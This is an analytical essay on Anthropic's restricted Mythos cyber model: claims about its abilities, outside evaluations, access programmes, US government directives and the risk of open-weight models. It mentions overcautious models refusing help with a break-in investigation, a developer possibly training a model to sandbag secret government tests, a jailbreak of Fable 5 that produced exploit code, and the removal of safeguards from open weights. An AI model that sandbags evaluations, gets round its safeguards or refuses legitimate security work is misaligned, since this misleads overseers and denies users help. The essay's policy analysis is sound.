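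Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, it reported on a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. Anthropic calculated that, at that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be of high or critical severity.

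The people who maintain the software were stricter still. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among the findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Most of what Mythos found was real, so the sceptics who suspected a mass of invented bugs were wrong, but those who doubted that so many were serious had a point.

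Garrity also doubted how many of the findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, since maintainers hadn't finished with most of the 2,736 entries. Anthropic had withdrawn about 9% of the total, though that share could rise as maintainers work through the rest.

### Could a small model have found the same flaws?

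The most widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the functions containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole chain of errors, while another classified the code as secure.

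The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* took this test and another study as signs that small open models could reproduce most of the analysis Anthropic had shown. But AISLE had done much of the work by choosing the function, whereas Mythos started with entire programs. The forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes a similar objection about how much help the small models received, and lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among those who cited AISLE. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that open models could find and exploit such a flaw by themselves.

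A follow-up exposed a more serious weakness, the small models' tendency to flag safe code. After a reader noticed that one model reported the FreeBSD flaw even in the corrected code, AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time. Only one consistently classed the new code as safe, and four usually or always raised a false alarm. A large program has thousands of functions, nearly all of them free of serious flaws, so a tool that flags most of them would give its users little idea where to look.

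Semgrep, which also sells security tools, made the task harder by giving models the whole OpenBSD file. *Needles and haystacks* reports that none of five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. This supports the view that AISLE's test left out the hard part. It doesn't prove that Mythos is better at that part, because Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times and nobody has published a test that gave the other models as many attempts.

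AISLE's result therefore does little to weaken Anthropic's claim about exploits, but it shows that cheap models can do some of the analysis once something has narrowed the search. AISLE argues that the surrounding system, which chooses the code and checks the answers, matters more than the model. That may be true, but AISLE sells such a system and later promoted it under the title *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*.

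### Outside tests

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Gary Marcus objected in April that Anthropic's claims lacked an outside comparison. Anthropic had mainly compared Mythos with its own earlier models, so readers couldn't tell how it ranked against a rival's model, an established bug-finding tool or a skilled person with the same budget.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied part of the missing comparison that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding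 in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

The simulated network had no defenders, however, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, poorly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

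In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos became the first model to complete the industrial simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 had also completed the company-network attack. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, AISI wrote that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier trend, in which the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. AISI couldn't yet tell whether a faster trend had begun.

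If a competitor's model reached a similar level so soon, Anthropic hadn't made up Mythos's capability for publicity. But the competitor's model also makes it harder to present Mythos as uniquely dangerous, and withholding Mythos from the public gives less protection when another company sells something similar.

How similar the two models were depends partly on which version of Mythos was tested. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. It found that an early version of Mythos was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly stronger at writing exploits. On the index, the partner version was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic supported the development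 of two academic benchmarks behind this result, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The result also draws on AISI's simulations, so it doesn't depend only on tests connected to the company.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who spend far more on searching will find more flaws, even with an older tool.

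The test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, makes this explanation more plausible. Developers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was genuine, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead maintainer, said he saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws any better than the earlier tools. One unusually well-checked program can't settle the question, but this is one of the few cases where Mythos searched code that other AI tools had already checked.

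Khlaaf and Marcus's objection is therefore much weaker for exploits, where an outside government body has compared Mythos with other models. It still applies to finding vulnerabilities. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The published evidence doesn't support that claim either, because nobody has yet run a fair comparison.

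### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos by saying defenders would use the time to fix their software. At first the public could see little sign of this. A week after the announcement, VulnCheck searched the standard public register of vulnerabilities and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one was explicitly linked to Glasswing.

On May 22 Anthropic opened a dashboard that counts the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records the first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones.

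| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed roughly doubled while the number of reports more than tripled, but most flaws were still unfixed. In May, Anthropic explained that it was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw, that maintainers sometimes issue a fix without announcing it, and that volunteers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November the 90 days had passed for everything reported by the end of July, so the early date no longer explains much of the backlog, though overload probably does.

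Schneier found the May figures "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic had a reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but its records of patched ones were hard to follow. In June, VulnCheck found only 27 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without appearing there, which didn't necessarily break the April promise because it allowed up to 135 days. When Garrity looked again, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, and in bulk, which may account for part of the gap. Outsiders still couldn't reconcile its figures, so the "trust us" complaint still applies to Anthropic's records, though not to its secrecy about unpatched flaws.

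The slow repairs make the quick head start Anthropic hoped for less likely, but they strengthen its case that the capability is dangerous. If developers can't keep up with reports from a company trying to help them, they would be worse off against attackers who find the same flaws and report nothing. Fixing a flaw doesn't end the danger either, because many users install updates late. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, although the published examples needed a permission that is disabled on most well-secured machines.

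### Who gained from the announcement

Anthropic clearly benefited from Glasswing, which Schneier called "a fantastic PR move". Press outlets around the world repeated the company's account of its own product. The $100 million in credits introduced Mythos to some of the largest software companies, which would later pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised restricted releases of this kind as "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, which took the remark from the technology site Ars Technica. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and had faced the same accusation over GPT-2.

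The restriction also cost Anthropic sales, because it couldn't offer its best model to most of its customers, though not for long. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks, and Fable 5, a commercial version with filters. Critics took the short interval as a sign that the April warning was meant to build demand.

In April, Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview itself, but said it wanted users to have models of the same class once it had better safeguards. The timing is still awkward. In a May 22 update, it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of these models. Eighteen days later, it judged its own safeguards good enough to sell a model of this class. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or Anthropic had nearly finished them when it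 wrote the update, and it's impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Mythos shows how the accusation of marketing can be true while the other two are false. Anthropic gained publicity and customers, and AISI's tests confirmed that the model could carry out attacks no earlier model had completed. Those results hold whether or not the company profited, but they don't show that Anthropic restricted the model for the public's sake.

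Testers could check whether a lab has exaggerated a model's capability by giving several models the same unfamiliar programs, budget and supporting tools. They would then count the real flaws, false alarms and working exploits without knowing which model had produced each report. AISI and Epoch AI have come close to this for exploits. A test like this for finding flaws could still show that Mythos is barely better than models that were already on sale, which would mean Anthropic had exaggerated that half of its claim.

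The danger depends on attackers and defenders as well as the model. Some sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but a few weeks without a disaster can't rule out a slower rise in break-ins. The version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners used was also stronger. Better evidence would come from tests against networks with active defenders, which AISI plans to run, and from records of real attacks before and after comparable models became widely available. If defended networks withstood the tests and successful attacks didn't increase, Anthropic would have overstated the danger even if every exploit it described was real.

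A company's motive is harder to test, since a sincere lab and a cynical one could issue the same press release. It helps if the lab says in advance what would make a release acceptable. OpenAI set no such condition for GPT-2 in February 2019. Anthropic said that models like Mythos would need better safeguards before release, but didn't define this precisely enough for outsiders to tell when it had met the condition. If a lab named the tests its safeguards had to pass and let an independent body run them, the public could see whether the lab based a later release on the results or on its sales plan.

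## Who should decide who gets a restricted model?

A lab that restricts a model good at finding software flaws hopes that the people it admits will start repairing their own programs before attackers get the model. If everyone got it on the same day, an attacker would need only one unfixed flaw, while a software company would have to find its flaws, write the repairs and wait for customers to install them.

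The defenders' head start lasts until someone offers a similar model to the public. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The defenders had less time than that for some skills, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on several attack tests.

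For the plan to work, the lab has to admit the right defenders and keep everyone else out, and the defenders have to finish their repairs before rivals catch up. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Project Glasswing included only about 200 organisations after its June expansion. The number of partners understates the protection, though, because a maintainer's fix benefits everyone who installs it. Anthropic chose partners with this in mind, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

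Each new partner also makes a leak more likely, because it adds staff whose accounts a criminal could steal and sometimes has business ties that worry a government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic can cut off a partner's access within minutes, but the partner will still know about the flaws it has already found.

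Repairs have been the weakest part of the plan. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched in November, as far as it knew. A joint report by three security bodies, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. But CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on a model that anyone can use, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those users were probably fixing their own code with paid staff, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software. If so, many maintainers need help fixing flaws more than they need a better model for finding them.

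Anthropic's first round of support did little about this. Besides the credits for using Mythos, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it later announced another $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, and made patching live flaws one of the fund's three aims. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to check it.

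### From chosen partners to application forms

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access, and open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

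Anthropic explained what the partners had in common and said that new ones would have to meet its security requirements. Neither announcement listed those requirements or explained how the company chose between similar applicants. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access.

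OpenAI was already running a similar system. Axios reports that it vetted security researchers and organisations and gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malicious software and analysing attacks, while everyone else got the ordinary version. Anthropic made the same split in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have stronger filters for the public than for Glasswing partners.

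On October 6, Anthropic opened restricted access to applicants it hadn't picked. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include the company's Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
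| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand has made reviews longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a government-issued photo ID, a description of the work and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must also give its registration details and confirm that it has security controls such as replacing its access keys at least every seven days. Applicants for the middle tier must provide evidence of professional testing. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference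 with private details removed.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. The rules include no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic, and the company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, so companies that Anthropic picked in the spring keep an advantage over newcomers.

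Even so, the published rules partly address the complaint that restricted access shuts out small maintainers. In April, a volunteer maintaining a widely used program had to hope that Anthropic considered the program important enough to be given access. Since October, that volunteer has been able to read the conditions, apply for a Mythos model and expect an answer in about two days.

### Objections to letting a company choose

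Axios called the two labs "kingmakers" because access to their models had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use Mythos from the first day of Glasswing. Rivals outside the programme had to compete with weaker tools. For Axios, the open question was whether approved users would build products that nobody else could match.

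Anthropic's current rules limit this advantage because approval covers only work on an applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service, and it can't yet sell a product that lets customers send their own requests to the model. This restriction has a good security reason, because otherwise an approved firm's customers could use the model without being vetted. But it also adds to Anthropic's power by letting the company decide which security services can use its best models, while it sells Claude Security itself and may compete with some applicants.

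Members of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote to the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, about who gets left out when access is restricted. They asked for a federal plan to widen controlled access for trusted defenders and to help the software industry check and patch flaws. They accepted that access should stay controlled, but didn't want to leave the whole job to Anthropic and its partners.

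Letting a company choose who gets access may also discourage criticism. A partner that expects to need the next model has a reason to praise the current one publicly and keep its complaints private, even if the lab never threatens anyone. Published rules weaken this pressure by tying loss of access to misuse, but a partner may still worry about how the lab will use its discretion.

The broadest objection is that a private company is making decisions that affect public safety. When Anthropic decides which water utilities get help first, the people who drink the water have no say. Outsiders also couldn't predict or challenge the release of Fable 5, because the company hadn't published a test that its safeguards had to pass. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

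### What the government did in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well models can carry out cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

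Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of these models. Under it, a developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and would work with the government to select those partners. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, noted that an earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days. The order contained no guidance on how to choose the partners or how long they should have a model before the public did.

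The order's section on frontier models also said that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model. This reassured developers less than it might have, because the section did not limit the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic received the department's directive on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive was an export control, a rule that normally requires a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. American law can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop every foreign national from using either model, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality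 as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. In a June 18 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) said the directive raised important questions for the wider AI industry.

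Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

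When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government never published its own case, so there is little public evidence to weigh against Anthropic's.

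The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which was open only to vetted partners, who already faced fewer safeguards. The officials' worry about partners with links to China may explain it better, since it concerned who had the model. Without the government's reasons, this remains a guess.

Many security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* names Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, as one of them. The signatories argued that Mythos models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that Fable 5 had protections against offensive use.

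On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies listed in an annex to his letter. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, and partners in other countries still had to wait. European officials and other American allies said they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. Anthropic had also left out most of the world when it chose who got access, but its June expansion had included organisations in more than 15 countries.

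The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that customers would regain access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

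Anthropic made these commitments, which may be sensible, while it was trying to get its best products back on sale, and there was no public standard for what the government could ask in return. The company wanted clear rules too. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first measure.

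### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

On the day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI announced three models in its GPT-5.6 series but gave them only to a small group of partners, which it didn't name publicly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the government had asked the company to start this way, and that the company had told officials who the partners were. Bloomberg reported that 20 of the partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

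It isn't clear how much control officials had over the list. In its post, OpenAI says only that it told the government about the partners' participation. Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. That would be a much stronger power than receiving a list, because officials could keep a company out simply by not acting.

Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a full release, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it would keep the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

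OpenAI also picks customers, which weakens the objection. It uses its cyber programme to decide which researchers get less restricted models, and defenders it turns down lose those tools just as they would if a government refused them. But a company can withhold only its own product, so a rejected customer may find another supplier. A government that applies the same policy to every leading American lab can close off most of the alternatives.

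### Critics who wanted oversight

Several of the people who objected to the government's actions had asked for more government involvement. Anthropic argued that the state should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier lab could release anything. That follows if, as Anthropic believes, perfect resistance to jailbreaks is currently impossible. The government hadn't said what its standard for recalling a model was.

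In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the end of a policy under which the government imposed no restrictions, gathered no information and built no expertise. But he called opaque, case-by-case decisions by the White House "maximally Not The Way". He thought the first few weeks of delay would do little harm, because labs need that time for other preparations anyway. He considered a delay of several months more serious, since he put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly nine months. He quoted the commentator Andrew Curran, who said the policy slows only releases, so the labs can keep training better models while the public waits.

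Five Democratic senators made a similar case in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3. They wrote that the government couldn't be passive about dangerous abilities, but that even a justified intervention could do harm if nobody could predict the next one. They asked officials to explain:

- what standards they used to restrict a model, and under which laws
- how they would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger
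- who would take the decision, and how a company could answer the evidence or appeal
- what legal authority they had for asking a company to change its model under the threat of export controls

The senators also argued that unpredictable access would push customers towards Chinese models, but their evidence was thin. They noted that shares in one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June 12 directive, which is evidence of investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour. They also cited a company that had turned to a Chinese model while investigating a break-in, but it did so because overcautious American models refused to help, not because of a government suspension. The argument is still plausible, since a business that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep a second supplier.

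The voluntary framework could have answered some of the senators' questions, but the White House chose not to publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the White House presented the framework on August 4 to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. People briefed on the document told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defined neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Axios couldn't establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could.

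In September, 28 advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source labs and could help the big companies shape regulation in their own favour. Stan (2026) made the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News confirmed in September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

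The complaint is stronger for small closed labs than for open-source ones. Axios reported that the framework excludes open models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release, so their developers have no review to prepare for. The larger labs had at least seen the document, but a small lab with a closed model can't tell whether it will qualify for review or what it should build to pass.

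The government has a reason to keep its cyber tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. The 28 groups accepted that officials might withhold parts of the framework for reasons like this. But publishing which office makes the decision, how long it has and where to appeal would not help a developer cheat the tests.

### Company choice, state choice and published rules

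The events of 2026 offer a rough comparison of three ways to choose who gets a restricted model.

| | A company chooses | Officials choose case by case | Applicants qualify under published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The company answers to its customers and investors, but needn't explain a refusal | Officials answer to Congress and the courts, but Congress had to ask what the standards were | Applicants can compare a decision with the rules, though they still need somewhere to appeal |
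| Speed | Anthropic took eight weeks to go from about 50 partners to about 200 | The suspension took hours, the partial return two weeks and the full return 18 days | Anthropic aims for two days in its lowest tier and two weeks in the next |
| Risk of abuse | The company can favour good customers or shut out competitors | Officials can punish a company or trade approval for other concessions | Whoever writes the rules can fit them to large, established firms |

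The government was fastest at stopping access to a model that might be dangerous, the task where speed matters most. A company may hesitate to withdraw a product that earns money, and an application process doesn't help in an emergency. But the June directive was too broad for the problem Anthropic described, and correcting it took far longer than issuing it. A power to suspend a model would do less harm if officials had to give the company written reasons at once and review the decision within days.

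Letting the state decide case by case also carries the greatest risk of abuse, because an official who controls a company's main product can ask for almost anything. Mowshowitz expected the White House to treat Anthropic with more suspicion than OpenAI and to use access as leverage on other matters. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the government wasn't simply targeting Anthropic. It doesn't show that the government treated the two companies equally, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after launching.

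A company or a government still has to decide how to apply published rules, but publishing them makes favouritism easier to spot. If Anthropic rejected a small testing firm that met every condition and admitted a large one that didn't, the small firm could point to the difference. In April it would have had no published conditions to cite. The rules can also be unfair, for example by making a new firm wait a year before it can use the easier route into the middle tier, but critics can see that condition and argue against it.

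For routine access, Anthropic's published tiers are therefore a better model than its first list of partners or the government's annex. They would be better still if rejected applicants could appeal to someone outside the company. Federal policy hasn't moved in that direction so far. In December, the White House and six companies set milestones for their voluntary accord. As Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them, the milestones cover outside auditors, board committees and controls on how models behave, but not who gets to use the models.

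Organisations outside the United States have the least protection. Suppose a Dutch electricity company wants to test its grid with the least restricted version of Mythos. It has to apply to an American company, which will review the application with the American government and has set no deadline for an answer. If they reject the application, the Dutch government can complain but has no formal part in the decision.

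## Does publishing a model's weights give too much away?

The Dutch electricity company could instead download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that can find software flaws and write exploits for them. Since August 2026, anyone has been able to download it without permission, including people who want to break into the company's grid.

Critics of open-weight releases argue that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, monitor how people use them, or stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

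### What a developer gives up

Supporters of open weights agree that nobody can undo publication. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such models, conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that even if hosting sites take the file down, people who already have copies can share them directly with one another. Vetting people before they download the file doesn't help much either. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon spread beyond that group.

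How well anyone can monitor an open model depends on where people run it. Nobody else sees what happens on a user's own computer, and a company that rents out general-purpose servers may not know which model its customer is running. But some companies specialise in hosting models, and a developer could arrange for them to watch for misuse, though a careful criminal would avoid those hosts. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so it needs expensive hardware that most users will have to rent.

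There is good evidence that users can remove safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse. Filters and account bans can't replace that training, because they work only while the developer controls access. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 and weakened its refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities.

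Attackers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards, because several recent open models refuse little to begin with. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of two of these models. A third, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped testers develop exploits without refusing, according to The Decoder.

Safeguards on closed models fail too, as Amazon's researchers showed when they got past Fable 5's. But Anthropic could train a new filter and apply it to every user at once. If Z.ai publishes a safer version of GLM-5.3, attackers can keep using the old one.

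### How to work out the added risk

A developer's loss of control over a model does harm only if people use the model to do damage they couldn't have done otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if anyone can find the same description online.

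They apply their six-step method to software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the method doesn't favour either side.

An assessor first specifies who would attack, with what resources and how. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category, because a model may help much more with finding a flaw than with writing malicious software, or the reverse. A lone hacker might also gain a great deal from a model that would add nothing to a spy agency's existing tools.

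The assessor then asks how large the risk would be without open models. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, and they have long had automated help in finding one. Fuzzing tools, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash.

Companies already put several barriers between an attacker and anything valuable, so one flaw is rarely enough to get through. They can search their own code with the same tools attackers use, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.

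The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of criminals successfully using an open model to automate the search for vulnerabilities. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, but a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a criminal.

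The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models can also help defenders, for instance by widening the range of inputs a fuzzing tool tries or explaining what a suspicious file does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than intruders do.

Finally, the assessor states the assumptions behind the result. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

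They concluded that the marginal risk of open models depended on the type of misuse. It was low for automated vulnerability detection but not for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, the harm was well documented, and closed services could at least enforce some limits.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six hadn't proved that open models add risk, but the review didn't rule that risk out. The method also can't weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

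### How far behind are open models?

How much a release gives away depends heavily on what people can already use. Publishing a model that can perform an attack adds almost nothing if an older open model can already do it, but if only closed models can, publication gives the skill to people whom those models' developers would have refused or banned. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that, even without such a model, researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos was finding. That lowers the marginal risk from experts, but not necessarily from attackers who lack their skills.

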